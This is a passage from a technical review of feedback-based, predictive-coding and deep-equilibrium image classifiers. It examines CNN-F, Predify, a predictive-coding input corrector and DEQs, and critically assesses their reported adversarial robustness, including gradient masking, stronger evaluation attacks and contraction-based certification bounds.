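$$\mathrm{AdaReLU}(f) = \begin{cases}\max(f,0) & g\ge 0\\ \max(-f,0) & g<0\end{cases} \qquad \mathrm{AdaPool}(f) = \begin{cases}\mathrm{MaxPool}(f) & g\ge 0\\ -\mathrm{MaxPool}(-f) & g<0\end{cases}$$

AdaReLU gives a nonzero output when the feedforward activity f and the feedback g have the same sign. With f = 2, the output is 2 if g is positive and 0 if g is negative. AdaPool picks the largest value in a region if the feedback is positive and the smallest if it is negative, so a region with the values 4, 1, −2 and 3 gives 4 or −2. The definition of AdaReLU may be missing a minus sign. For f = −3 and a negative g, the definition gives 3, but the proof multiplies f by a switch value of 1, which gives −3.

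### The update and its step size

To classify an image, CNN-F works as follows:

1. It computes the features h with the first k layers and runs the rest of the network with the ordinary ReLU and max-pooling operations. This gives a first label and a first set of switches.
2. It runs the generative model from the label down to layer k. Instead of committing to one label, it uses the scores for all of them, which preserves its uncertainty.
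3. It moves the features part of the way toward the generated ones.
4. It runs the upper layers again with AdaReLU and AdaPool, adjusting each layer in the same way, and obtains a new label and new switches.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of iterations.

With step size η, the adjustments are

$$\hat h \leftarrow \hat h + \eta\,\big(g(k) - \hat h\big), \qquad f(\ell) \leftarrow f(\ell) + \eta\,\big(g(\ell) - f(\ell)\big)$$

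Self-consistency calls for η = 1, which replaces the features entirely. Huang and colleagues found that a partial update made training easier and the network more robust, and they used η = 0.1 in their main experiments. After two iterations, the features entering the upper layers are then

$$\hat h_2 = 0.81\,h + 0.09\,g_1 + 0.1\,g_2$$

where g₁ and g₂ are the features generated in the two iterations. The original features keep 81% of the weight, along with whatever the perturbation did to them. The feedback is thus a modest correction, unlike Defense-GAN's replacement of the whole image.

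### What Theorem 2.1 proves

The paper's main theorem has three parts. First, the most probable features given a label and switches are the generated ones, ĥ = g(k), because under the model, features have a Gaussian distribution centered on g(k). Second, a convolutional network with AdaReLU and AdaPool computes p(y|h, z), the label probabilities that follow from the DGM by Bayes' rule. Third, if everything else is held fixed, these two operators select the best switches for one layer.

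The second part is the most informative. Take generation down to the pixels, and let g_y be the image the model generates for label y with the switches z. Bayes' rule gives

$$\log p(y|x,z) = -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|x-g_y\|^2 + \log p(z|y) + \log p(y) + \text{const}$$

$$\|x-g_y\|^2 = \|x\|^2 - 2\,g_y^{\top}x + \|g_y\|^2$$

The term ‖x‖² is the same for every label. To remove the other unwanted terms, the theorem needs three constancy assumptions:

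- The generated image or features have the same L2 norm for every label and every setting of the switches.
- All labels are equally common.
- The factor that normalizes p(z|y), a sum over all possible settings of the switches, is the same for every label.

The score for label y then depends only on the match g_yᵀx and a term for the biases. Because (Wᵀy)ᵀx = yᵀ(Wx), generating an image from the label and comparing it with the input gives the same number as passing the input up through the layers of a convolutional network and reading the score for that label, provided the switches are the same.

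Differences in norm between generated images can change the network's prediction. Suppose the input is (1, 0), the generated cat is (1, 0) and the generated dog is (3, 0). The generative model favors "cat" because the generated cat is identical to the input, but the network predicts "dog" because the match score is 3 for dog and 1 for cat. Huang and colleagues divide each layer's activity by its L2 norm, which they call instance normalization, to bring the network closer to the first assumption, but this does not guarantee the third.

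The theorem shows that once the switches are set, each pass has the same form as an ordinary convolutional network, and such networks can be very sensitive to perturbations. It doesn't prove that the iterations converge, that the final label is right, or that the decision boundary is farther from the image. CNN-F's switches can also flip when the input changes, and each flip changes the generated features abruptly. CNN-F therefore lacks the kind of guarantee that analysis by synthesis had, and any gain in robustness has to be measured.

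### Results after training on clean images

CNN-F is trained with three losses, computed at every iteration. Cross-entropy rewards predicting the correct label, a reconstruction loss penalizes the squared distance between the input's features and their reconstruction, and a similar loss at intermediate layers stabilizes training.

Huang and colleagues first trained a small CNN-F on unperturbed Fashion-MNIST images and attacked it with a single gradient step and with 40 steps of PGD. It was more accurate than a plain convolutional network under both attacks. Accuracy under attack rose with the number of iterations used in training. A model trained with five iterations corrected some of its wrong labels as it iterated, and this helped more when the perturbations were larger.

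These perturbations targeted the label from the first pass. The later iterations compute a different function of the image, so they would correct some of the errors even if the final decision boundary were as close to the image as the first. The correction shows that an attack on the first pass does not transfer fully to the last, but it doesn't show how well CNN-F would withstand a strong attack on the last pass.

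The team also plotted a two-dimensional slice through the space of Fashion-MNIST images around one test image. In the slice, the feedback moved points across decision boundaries toward the original image, as the team had hoped. But the slice follows only the image's two largest principal components, and an attacker may find a closer boundary in the other 782 dimensions.

### Results after adversarial training

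The next experiments combined CNN-F with adversarial training. Seven steps of PGD against the network's first pass produced the perturbed images. The network trained on both clean and perturbed images, with an added loss that pulled the features generated for a perturbed image toward those of its clean original.

The gains were small on Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.1. The lowest accuracy under any attack was 77.09% for the plain network and 78.34% for CNN-F, or 79.55% when CNN-F averaged the scores from all its iterations. The gains on CIFAR-10 were larger. The table gives accuracies at ε = 8/255, averaged over three training runs, for a 40-layer network and a CNN-F of the same architecture with two iterations. The SPSA attack estimates the gradient by shifting all the pixels at once in random directions and comparing the losses.

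| Attack | Plain network | CNN-F, last output | CNN-F, averaged outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.09% | 78.68% | 80.27% |
| PGD on the first pass | 42.31% | 48.90% | 48.72% |
| PGD on the whole loop | 42.31% | 49.35% | 55.02% |
| SPSA on the first pass | 66.61% | 68.75% | 71.56% |
| SPSA on the whole loop | 66.61% | 51.46% | 58.83% |
| Perturbations made on the plain network | — | 66.19% | 67.09% |
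| Lowest | 42.31% | 48.90% | 48.72% |

In 2020, CNN-F improved on its baseline by 6.6 percentage points. The standard deviations across runs were 0.5 points for the baseline and 1.3 for CNN-F, so chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain the gap. Both networks score far below the roughly 75% that larger static networks have since reached, but the comparison with the baseline is the relevant test of whether feedback helps.

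### Attacking the loop worked worse than attacking its first pass

PGD on the whole loop was usually weaker than PGD on the first pass alone, one of the standard signs of gradient masking. The gap was largest in versions of the network that reconstructed features at an earlier point, so that more layers were inside the loop:

| Reconstruction to | Output | PGD on the first pass | PGD on the whole loop |
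|---|---|---|---|
| Block 3 | Last | 46.03% | 60.48% |
| Block 4 | Last | 47.97% | 56.40% |
| Block 5 | Last | 48.90% | 49.35% |
| Block 3 | Averaged | 45.61% | 67.44% |
| Block 4 | Averaged | 47.03% | 63.59% |
| Block 5 | Averaged | 48.72% | 55.02% |

With reconstruction to block 3 and averaged outputs, the complete network misclassified 54.39% of the images under the first-pass attack and 32.56% under the end-to-end attack. The end-to-end attack therefore failed to find a working perturbation that existed within the bound for at least 21.8% of the test images. The network's training had not included this kind of attack, which should have made it more effective.

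Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the end-to-end attack is weak and give two reasons. AdaReLU and AdaPool are not differentiable, so the attacker has to approximate their gradients, and the unrolled network is several times deeper than the plain one.

The first reason is probably more important. Suppose a unit has f = 2 and its feedback g falls from 0.01 to −0.01. Its output drops from 2 to 0, but the derivative with respect to g is zero on both sides of the jump, so the true gradient does not reflect the drop. An attacker needs a good substitute gradient to exploit such jumps. Depth is a less convincing explanation at two iterations and η = 0.1, because the original features reach the final pass with a weight of 0.81, which gives the loop a direct path along which the gradient hardly shrinks.

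The first-pass attack avoids both problems because the first pass is an ordinary convolutional network. But it searches for an image that the first pass mislabels, and the feedback then corrects some of these errors. The other attack targets the right output but has poor gradients. The 48.90% is the lower of the two attacks' figures, so it is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, which could be much lower.

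In one passage, Huang and colleagues interpret the gap differently. They associate the end-to-end figures with an attacker who cannot access the network's internal iterations, and suggest that a defender facing such an attacker might choose settings that raise those figures. For example, increasing the weight of the loss on clean images from 0.05 to 0.5 raised accuracy under end-to-end PGD from 49.35% to 59.16%, but lowered it under first-pass PGD from 48.90% to 45.98%. If the end-to-end attack fails because its gradients are poor, tuning the network this way may simply make the gradients worse. An attacker who knows the weights can also compute the first-pass perturbation without observing any internal iteration.

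### The checks for masking

The team reported the lowest figure as the network's result and added SPSA and transferred perturbations to check for masked gradients. Neither attack broke CNN-F more often than PGD did, so the network passes the usual black-box comparison.

SPSA was a weak attack here, though. On the plain CIFAR-10 network, where PGD had accurate gradients, SPSA left 66.61% accuracy, while PGD left 42.31%. On Fashion-MNIST, SPSA left 87.33%, less than three points below clean accuracy. SPSA would therefore outperform PGD only if gradient masking were severe. The transferred perturbations were not much stronger on CIFAR-10, leaving 66.19% accuracy.

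The SPSA results also suggest that a better attack might lower CNN-F's accuracy much further. When SPSA targeted the whole loop instead of the first pass, accuracy at CNN-F's last output fell from 68.75% to 51.46%. As expected, the whole loop is a much better target for an attack that does not depend on the network's own gradients. PGD gained nothing from the same change. With its access to gradients, PGD lowered the plain network's accuracy by 24 points more than SPSA did, but when both attacks targeted the whole loop of CNN-F, the difference was only two points. If accurate gradients gave a 24-point advantage there as well, CNN-F's accuracy would be about 27%, below that of the plain network. This is a rough extrapolation, since the advantage need not be the same for both networks.

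### What else could explain the gain

Even if 48.90% held up, the comparison would not show that feedback at test time is responsible, because CNN-F and the plain network differ in several other ways. They do have similar numbers of parameters, since CNN-F reuses the plain network's weights in its feedback.

The most serious alternative explanation is the reconstruction loss, which pulls the features of a perturbed image toward those of its clean original and could make the feedforward layers more robust. Lamb and colleagues trained the autoencoders in their fortified networks with a similar target and got small gains without a feedback loop. A fair test would be to train the plain network with a decoder and the same losses, then discard the decoder before testing.

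CNN-F also differs from standard adversarial training in its loss on clean images, but this loss is less likely to explain the gain, because increasing its weight made the network less accurate under the first-pass attack. The extra computation may matter more. With two iterations, CNN-F runs its upper layers forward three times and adds the generative passes, in both training and testing. A deeper or wider static network with the same computation might do as well, as larger feedforward networks matched recurrent ones on Maniquet and colleagues' degraded photographs.

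Huang and colleagues also calculated the minimum accuracy in a way that favors CNN-F. They averaged accuracy over all images for each attack, then took the lowest average. Counting an image as broken if any attack succeeds is stricter. For example, if first-pass PGD and end-to-end PGD each leave 49 of 100 images correctly classified, and each breaks five images that the other does not, the lowest average is 49%, but only 44 images survive both attacks. For the plain network, the two forms of PGD are the same attack, so the stricter count would probably lower its accuracy less.

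Referees raised some of these points before NeurIPS accepted *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback* (2020). On the paper's review page, one referee asked whether the extra losses alone could explain the results and whether a feedforward network could have analogous losses. Another asked whether the plain network also had instance normalization, a third whether an attack specific to CNN-F was possible, and a fourth how CNN-F compared with other networks designed for robustness.

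The biological evidence also weakened during review. The submission claimed that feedback made the network's activity a better match for neurons in two areas of the monkey visual cortex, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex. According to one referee, the authors' reply showed that VGG16, a standard static network, predicted V4 activity better than CNN-F did, although CNN-F kept an advantage in the inferior temporal cortex. The NeurIPS area chair wrote that the original comparison appeared flawed and recommended acceptance mainly for the idea's novelty.

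### An attack that would settle the question

Searches by the paper's title turn up no independent re-evaluation of CNN-F. Re-evaluating it would take little compute by the standards of iterative defenses, because the network is deterministic and small enough that two iterations fit easily in memory.

The attack would use BPDA, with a smooth blend in place of AdaReLU in the backward pass:

$$\tilde\sigma(f,g) = s\,\max(f,0) + (1-s)\max(-f,0), \qquad s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta g}}$$

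The blend's derivative with respect to g is not zero, unlike the true derivative, so the attacker can see that pushing the feedback below zero would turn a unit off. The constant β controls how closely the blend follows the real jump. A large β makes the blend accurate but gives almost no gradient away from g = 0, so an evaluator would try several values. AdaPool and the binary switches in the feedback need similar substitutes.

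With these gradients, the evaluator would run several hundred steps of APGD on the final output, starting both from random points and from the perturbations that the first-pass attack found. A second version would add the losses from the earlier iterations. The end-to-end attack can't do worse than the first-pass attack because it starts from the first-pass perturbations and keeps the best image found. The evaluator would then run Square, a black-box attack, on the remaining images and count an image as robust only if it survived every attack.

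The comparison would be a static network trained with the same reconstruction losses and given about the same computation. If CNN-F remained several points more accurate than this network, the feedback would very probably have moved the decision boundary. If both ended near the same accuracy, the losses or the added computation would explain the gain over the plain network. If CNN-F's accuracy were at or below 42.31%, its apparent gain would have come from attacks that could not account for the feedback loop.

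## Predictive coding added to trained image classifiers

Huang and colleagues trained CNN-F together with its feedback, so the extra training losses may account for part of its robustness. Adding feedback to an already trained classifier avoids this problem. In *Predify*, Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021) froze the weights of two static ImageNet classifiers and added feedback connections from each block of layers to the one before it. On the first pass, each network gives the same answers as its static classifier, so any later change comes from the feedback. The design follows predictive coding, the theory of the visual cortex that also inspired CNN-F.

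### Rao and Ballard's model

Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard introduced hierarchical predictive coding in 1999. In their account, each stage of the visual system predicts the activity of the stage below it, and the prediction errors travel upward to correct the stage that made the prediction.

With two stages, the first has activity r and predicts the image x as Ur, where U is a matrix of feedback weights. The second stage predicts r, and r^td denotes this top-down prediction. If we leave out a nonlinear function and the terms for prior probabilities, the total error is

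$$E = a\,\|x - Ur\|^2 + b\,\|r - r^{td}\|^2$$

and gradient descent on r, with step size η, gives

$$r \leftarrow r + \eta\big[a\,U^{\top}(x - Ur) + b\,(r^{td} - r)\big]$$

The first term in the brackets makes r a better description of the image, much as the reconstruction term does in sparse coding. The second term pulls r toward the higher stage's prediction. Suppose U = 1, the image value is 2, and the higher stage predicts 1. Then r settles at 1.5 if a = b, and at 1.25 if b = 3a.

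Strong top-down feedback can suppress noise if the higher stage's prediction is right, but an attacker who changes that stage's activity also changes its prediction.

### A loop trained only to classify

In 2018, Wen, Han and colleagues used similar updates in *Deep Predictive Coding Network for Object Recognition*. They trained all the weights, including the feedback weights, solely to produce the right label at the final timestep.

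Choksi and colleagues reran Wen and colleagues' code and found that the network did not behave as predictive coding theory requires. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the total reconstruction error grew exponentially over the timesteps. Accuracy stayed at chance level early on and rose only in the last few steps. Wen and colleagues had reported that accuracy rose from 60% with no cycles to more than 70% with six, but these figures came from seven separately trained networks, each tested at the timestep it was trained for.

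The static baseline was also weak. Small changes to the learning-rate schedule raised its accuracy from about 60% to 70%, and additional normalization layers raised it to an average of 72%, about the same as the recurrent network's. Those layers helped the recurrent network less. Choksi and colleagues had a reason to look for faults because they were proposing a competing method, but the stronger baseline is an ordinary feedforward network, so others can train it to check the result.

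Training a feedback loop only on its final label does not reward it for reducing prediction errors at earlier timesteps. The timesteps can instead function as additional layers, in which case the argument that the loop compares its predictions with the image no longer applies.

### The four terms of the Predify update

Choksi and colleagues instead trained the feedback weights to reconstruct each block's activity from that of the block above. For each clean training image, they ran the frozen classifier once, without iterating, and adjusted the feedback weights to improve this reconstruction. The training used no labels. They divided VGG16 into five blocks and EfficientNetB0, a newer and more accurate classifier, into eight.

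At test time, the activity eₙ of block n starts at its feedforward value. The network then repeats

$$e_n(t+1) = \beta\,W^f e_{n-1}(t+1) + \lambda\,d_n(t) + (1-\beta-\lambda)\,e_n(t) - \alpha\,\nabla\epsilon_{n-1}(t)$$

from the lowest block to the highest. The image e₀ never changes. The terms do the following:

- The feedforward term, with weight β, recomputes the block's activity from the block below. W^f stands for all the operations in the block.
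- The feedback term, with weight λ, pulls the activity toward dₙ, the prediction from the block above.
- The memory term retains part of the block's previous activity.
- The error-correction term, with weight α, changes the activity so that it predicts the block below more accurately. Here ε is the mean squared prediction error.

Rao and Ballard's model has no feedforward term. Choksi and colleagues added one because it made training more stable, and setting β to zero restores the original model. Their default values were β = 0.8, λ = 0.1 and α = 0.01.

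A small example with invented numbers shows how far one update moves a block. Suppose each block is a single number. The clean image has the value 1.2, but noise has raised it to 2. With a feedforward weight of 0.5, the first block's activity is 1.0 instead of 0.6. The second block happens to predict the clean value, 0.6. The feedback weight from the first block to the image is 1.8, so the first block reconstructs the image as 1.8. The error is (2 − 1.8)² = 0.04, and its derivative with respect to the activity is −2 × 1.8 × 0.2 = −0.72. The new activity is

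$$0.8(1.0) + 0.1(0.6) + 0.1(1.0) - 0.01(-0.72) = 0.9672$$

The feedback lowers the activity by 0.04, toward the clean value. Error correction, which makes the block fit the noisy image better, raises it by about 0.007. If the prediction stays at 0.6, further updates leave the activity near 0.966, because the feedforward term brings back the noisy value at every step. The loop therefore removes less than a tenth of the error in this block, even with a perfect prediction from above.

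These updates do little to hide the gradient. If the prediction stays fixed, the derivative of the first block's activity with respect to the image falls only from 0.5 to about 0.454 after one update. The network receives the image again at every timestep, so an attacker who unrolls the loop should get a usable gradient even after many steps.

### Results on noisy images

Choksi and colleagues added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the ImageNet validation images and compared accuracy on the first pass with accuracy after 15 timesteps.

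| σ | VGG16, first pass | VGG16, 15 steps | EfficientNetB0, first pass | EfficientNetB0, 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.63% | 71.47% | 77.29% | 75.35% |
| 0.5 | 35.61% | 38.59% | 57.66% | 56.24% |
| 0.75 | 16.69% | 18.46% | 37.11% | 41.05% |
| 1 | 5.59% | 7.05% | 17.03% | 23.59% |

VGG16 gained up to three percentage points at every noise level and lost almost nothing on clean images. EfficientNetB0 gained more under heavy noise, but lost 1.4 points at σ = 0.5 and 1.9 points without noise.

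The team attributes the gains to projection toward the manifold of natural images, the idea behind Defense-GAN. In both networks, the lowest feedback connection's reconstruction moved closer to the clean photograph over time, although the feedback had never been trained on noisy images. At σ = 1, the mean squared distance fell by only 6% for VGG16 and by less than 1% for EfficientNetB0.

A broader test used ImageNet-C, a benchmark with 19 types of corruption at five levels of severity. With the default coefficients, the updates reduced errors on additive noise (Gaussian, shot, impulse and speckle) but did not improve the mean corruption error, the benchmark's recommended score, which covers all types of corruption.

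The mean corruption error improved only after the team tuned the coefficients on images with Gaussian noise. In VGG16's first three blocks, tuning reduced β from 0.8 to between 0.2 and 0.4. With a constant prediction and no error correction, a block settles at a weighted average that gives the prediction a weight of λ/(β + λ). Tuning thus raised the prediction's weight in these blocks from 11% to 20%.

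The tuned coefficients also helped a version of EfficientNetB0 that was already robust to corruption. The method was harder to apply to ResNets, a common family of deep classifiers. Tuning the coefficients separately for each type of noise made ResNets more robust, but a single setting that worked for all types was difficult to find.

### When networks come to rely on feedback

Alamia and colleagues, from the same group, studied the choice of coefficients. They froze all the weights and trained only the coefficients, separately for each type and level of noise. If feedback were useless, training could reduce its coefficient to zero.

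In a three-layer network for CIFAR-10, the weights on feedback and error correction both grew with the noise. When the team removed the feedback, the weight on error correction roughly doubled, and accuracy under heavy noise fell. Feedback weights trained for reconstruction gave better accuracy on noisy images than weights trained for classification, which supports the criticism of Wen and colleagues' design.

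Among deeper networks, a ResNet whose five blocks shared one set of coefficients showed consistent but marginal gains on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. With a separate set for each block, its accuracy at the highest severity improved by about 6% on average. For EfficientNetB0 on ImageNet, the improvement exceeded 20% under the heaviest Gaussian noise and 15% under the heaviest salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. Feedback was strongest in the lower blocks and close to zero in the highest ones.

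These gains come partly from tuning to the noise, because the coefficients were trained for a particular noise type and level, while the static network was trained only on clean images. The three-layer predictive coding network had the same advantage over larger feedforward networks, which it outperformed at every noise level. A fairer control would also tune a similar number of parameters in the static networks, such as the strength of each block's output, to the same noise.

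Training increased error correction as the noise grew, but adding error correction to feedback had slightly reduced the three-layer network's robustness to attack. Tuning a network's coefficients on random noise may therefore make it more vulnerable to attack.

### Targeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers

For the adversarial test, Choksi and colleagues selected 1,000 ImageNet images that each network classified correctly at every timestep. They used only targeted attacks, which succeed if the network gives a particular wrong label, and kept each image's target label the same across timesteps. They attacked both networks with the Basic Iterative Method, which is PGD without a random start, under an L∞ bound. They also attacked EfficientNetB0 with PGD under an L2 bound and, on 100 images, with HopSkipJump, a decision-based attack.

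The attacks tended to succeed less often at later timesteps than on the first pass, though the trend reversed for a few perturbation sizes. The main results show only the difference in success rate from the first pass, which makes small changes easy to see but doesn't show how often the attacks succeeded overall. The appendix gives the absolute rates, and its curves shift slightly to the right at later timesteps, meaning that an attacker needs a slightly larger perturbation to succeed as often.

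These success rates do not measure robust accuracy. An attack that targets "toaster" counts as a failure if the network answers "hamster", even though that label is also wrong. The rates also cover only images that the network classifies correctly at every timestep. This excludes images that the feedback itself causes the network to misclassify, and such errors lowered EfficientNetB0's clean accuracy by nearly two points.

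How well the test measures the decision boundary depends on whether the gradients passed through all the timesteps, which neither the paper nor its appendix specifies. If the attacker used only the first pass's gradient, success rates could be lower at later steps just because the perturbations transferred imperfectly, as they did from CNN-F's first pass to its last. If the attacker unrolled the loop, the results would be better evidence that the boundary had moved. The team avoided unrolling VGG16 during training because of the computation involved, but an attack can work on a few images at a time, which takes much less memory.

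Two other results make gradient masking less likely to be the whole explanation. First, HopSkipJump needs no gradients, and its success rate also tended to fall over time. But the test used only 100 images, so each image counts for a percentage point. The attack must also search about 150,000 pixel values using labels alone, so it may stop far from the smallest perturbation that works. Second, feedback helped in Alamia and colleagues' small network, which they did unroll for the attack. However, their feedback weights were 0.33 and 0.5, compared with the default of 0.1 in the ImageNet networks.

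The feedback probably moved the decision boundary of the ImageNet networks slightly. Choksi and colleagues concede that they "remain far from state-of-the-art adversarial defenses", and suggest this is because they used no adversarial training and did not tune the coefficients for each attack. An untargeted attack through all the timesteps, combined with the perturbations that worked on the first pass, would give a robust accuracy to compare with the static classifier's.

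Choksi, Zalaffi and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing the impact of brain-inspired predictive coding dynamics*, applied GradCAM to these networks, which highlights the parts of an image that most influence a label. These maps can help explain what the feedback changes, but they do not measure how large a perturbation the network withstands.

### A predictive coding network that corrects the input

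Predictive coding can also run outside the classifier. In *Protecting Feed-Forward Networks from Adversarial Attacks Using Predictive Coding*, Ganjidoost and Orchard (2024) used a separate predictive coding network to alter images before a static classifier labeled them, which is a form of purification.

Their network has value units, which hold each layer's activity, and error units, which hold the differences between that activity and the prediction from above. Its energy is proportional to the sum of the squared errors. To correct an image, the system works in two stages:

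1. It fixes the network's input to the image and runs the network until its activity settles.
2. It releases the input and runs the network again, so that the pixels themselves change to lower the energy.

The classifier then labels the altered image. Ganjidoost and Orchard trained the corrector on a tenth of each dataset. Used alone as a classifier, it labeled 74.22% of MNIST test digits correctly but only 22.59% of CIFAR-10 test images, where guessing would give 10%.

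They made the adversarial images by attacking the static classifier without the corrector. They used the Carlini-Wagner attack to induce a chosen wrong label, and three untargeted attacks (the one-step gradient attack, the Basic Iterative Method and PGD) to change images within a fixed bound. The table gives the share of adversarial images that a convolutional classifier misclassified before and after correction. The columns separate images by whether the corrector itself classified the clean original correctly, and the rows for bounded attacks average the results of the three untargeted attacks.

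| Images and attack | Corrector right, before | Corrector right, after | Corrector wrong, before | Corrector wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | 73.95% | 11.60% | 87.66% | 37.76% |
| MNIST, bounded attacks | 22.41% | 16.46% | 37.12% | 37.24% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 99.96% | 17.48% | 100.00% | 8.00% |
| CIFAR-10, bounded attacks | 76.13% | 53.23% | 78.07% | 59.80% |

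The abstract claims robustness improvements of about 82% on MNIST and 65% on CIFAR-10. These figures match the average accuracy of two static classifiers on Carlini-Wagner images after correction. The average counts only images that had fooled the classifiers and whose originals the corrector had classified correctly. Correction helped much less against the bounded attacks. Ganjidoost and Orchard call the method ineffective against them and leave the reason for future work.

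A likely reason is that the Carlini-Wagner attack minimizes the perturbation, so a slight shift can often undo it, as with AutoAttack's images, whereas PGD can push the image farther into the wrong class. The CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation. After correction, the classifier misclassified 8.00% of the Carlini-Wagner images whose originals the corrector had misclassified and 17.48% of the others, so the benefit did not depend on the corrector recognizing the object. Gaussian blur also restored some of the labels, though on average it worked less well than the corrector.

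Ganjidoost and Orchard's explanation points to a stronger attack. They describe the energy as a landscape of valleys and suggest that a perturbed image usually stays in the same valley as its original, so lowering the energy brings it back. But if a perturbation pushes the image into another valley, the corrector moves it farther from the original, and both networks then mislabel it. An attacker who knows about the corrector can search for such perturbations by unrolling the correction or by using BPDA with the identity function. On CIFAR-10, the corrector misclassifies more than three-quarters of clean images, so many of them may already lie in or near the wrong valley.

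## Equilibrium models, neural ODEs and other networks of recurrent depth

Ganjidoost and Orchard's corrector lets one network settle and then hands the altered image to another for labeling. Other classifiers settle on the answer themselves. They apply the same layer again and again, feed each output back in as the next input, and read the label from the state they reach:

$$z_n = f(z_{n-1},\, x), \qquad n = 1, \dots, T$$

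A network with weight-tied depth has T layers that all share one set of weights. A deep equilibrium model (DEQ) extends this to infinite depth by using a numerical solver to find a state z\* = f(z\*, x) that the layer f leaves unchanged.

A neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE) replaces the separate steps with continuous time. A network v gives the rate at which the state changes, dz/dt = v(z), and a solver computes z(T) from the starting state z(0). The image, or features computed from it, sets only z(0), whereas in a DEQ the image enters at every step.

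*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) says that networks of this kind naturally resist perturbations because they drive their activity toward stable attractors, which are states that nearby states move toward. The mathematics supports the claim only under extra conditions.

### How far an equilibrium can move

Suppose that for any fixed image, one application of f shrinks the distance between two states to at most c < 1 times its size. Suppose also that changing the image by δ changes the output of f by at most b‖δ‖. Let z\* be the equilibrium for x and z′ the equilibrium for x + δ. Then

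$$\|z' - z^*\| \le \|f(z', x+\delta) - f(z^*, x+\delta)\| + \|f(z^*, x+\delta) - f(z^*, x)\| \le c\,\|z'-z^*\| + b\,\|\delta\|$$

and collecting the terms gives the contraction bound

$$\|z' - z^*\| \le \frac{b}{1-c}\,\|\delta\|$$

The bound can be tight. For example, the update z ← z/2 + x has c = 1/2 and b = 1, and its equilibrium, 2x, moves exactly twice as far as x.

If a linear layer reads the label from z\*, the bound also certifies robustness. Let m be the correct label's lead over another label and w the difference between the two labels' weight vectors. The other label can't overtake the correct one as long as

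$$\|\delta\| < \frac{m\,(1-c)}{b\,\|w\|}$$

With c = 0.5, b = 1, ‖w‖ = 1 and m = 1, this guarantees robustness to perturbations with an L2 length of up to 0.5, the usual bound for CIFAR-10. Perturbations within an L∞ bound of 8/255 can have an L2 length of up to 1.74, so m would have to be about 3.5 to cover them.

For a fixed image, the stability of the iteration depends only on c, but how far the equilibrium moves when the image changes also depends on b. The update z ← 100x is as stable as an iteration can be, because it reaches its equilibrium in one step from any starting state, but that equilibrium moves 100 times as far as x.

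The bound loosens as the network runs longer. If the clean and perturbed runs start from the same state, their states after T steps differ by at most b(1 + c + … + c^(T−1))‖δ‖. With c = 0.9 and b = 1, this bound is ‖δ‖ after one step, 6.5‖δ‖ after ten and 10‖δ‖ at equilibrium, because the perturbation enters again at every step. Extra iterations help only if they increase the correct label's lead faster than the bound grows.

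Many networks contract only near their equilibria, and for these even a small b gives no protection. An example is z ← tanh(3z + x), starting from z = 0. With x = 0.01 the state settles near 0.995, and with x = −0.01 it settles near −0.995. Both equilibria are very stable, since one step shrinks a small disturbance of the state to about 3% of its size. Yet changing the image by 0.02 is enough to make the network settle at the other equilibrium.

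The reverse can happen too. The update z ← max(0, −5z + x) with x = 1 jumps between 0 and 1 forever if it starts at 0. Its equilibrium, 1/6, is hard to reach by plain iteration but moves only a sixth as far as x. Monotone DEQs make use of this. Their layer has the form z = ReLU(Wz + Ux + k), where k is a constant vector, and training keeps vᵀ(I − W)v ≥ μ‖v‖² for every vector v and some μ > 0. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input or in the opposite direction, so a change Δz in the equilibrium satisfies Δzᵀ(WΔz + Uδ − Δz) ≥ 0. It follows that

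$$\mu\,\|\Delta z\|^2 \le \Delta z^{\top}(I-W)\,\Delta z \le \Delta z^{\top}U\delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \|\Delta z\| \le \frac{\|U\|}{\mu}\,\|\delta\|$$

In the example, W = −5, so μ = 6 and the bound is exactly 1/6. If training keeps ‖U‖/μ at 1 and ‖w‖ = 1, every image with a lead above 0.5 is certified robust to L2 perturbations of up to 0.5.

Several teams have certified the robustness of monotone DEQs. Yang and colleagues consider this work narrow because it restricts the form of the layer and the certification methods do not scale well. Their 2023 study covers general DEQs, which are not guaranteed to have an equilibrium.

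### Why intermediate states looked robust

Yang and colleagues first tested a DEQ without adversarial training. It had about as many parameters as ResNet-18, a common static network, and labeled 92.53% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Ten steps of ordinary PGD reduced its accuracy to 0%, so settling to an equilibrium gave this network no protection. The same attack also reduced accuracy to 0% at every earlier state of the solver except the first, where accuracy was 2% under attack and only 38.81% on clean images.

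The team then trained DEQs adversarially at ε = 8/255 in two ways. "Exact" training computed gradients by implicit differentiation, and "unrolling" training backpropagated through a few extra steps added after the solver's last state. Exact training with eight solver steps produced a network that never came near an equilibrium. At every step, applying the layer again would still have changed the state by more than 75% of its size. Restoring the equilibrium took 18 forward steps, whereas the unrolling-trained network came within 4% by the same measure in eight.

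In both setups, ordinary PGD left some intermediate states with much higher accuracy than the final one. This suggested a simple defense of stopping the solver early and classifying one of those states. It could plausibly work because an early state has passed through fewer perturbed steps, as in the growing sum above.

However, the attack used the gradient at the final state, while the early-exit defense classifies from an intermediate one. The backward solver does not account for the path the forward solver took. When Yang and colleagues estimated gradients at the intermediate states, the early-exit defense collapsed. They also tested a defense that averages all the solver's states before classification, attacking it with both single-state and averaged gradients. The next table gives the lower of the results from their two methods of estimating gradients, under 10-step PGD.

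| Training | State used for the label | Gradient from the final state | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolling, 8 solver steps | Final | 42.67% | 42.67% |
| Unrolling, 8 solver steps | Early | 51.90% | 29.38% |
| Unrolling, 8 solver steps | Average | 49.02% | 47.12% |
| Exact, 50 solver steps | Final | 36.70% | 36.70% |
| Exact, 50 solver steps | Early | 73.93% | 12.44% |
| Exact, 50 solver steps | Average | 39.18% | 39.18% |

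For each training setup, the team scored each defense under its strongest attack and took the best score as the overall white-box result. This was 47.12% for unrolling with eight steps and 39.18% for exact training with 50, and averaging was the best defense in both setups.

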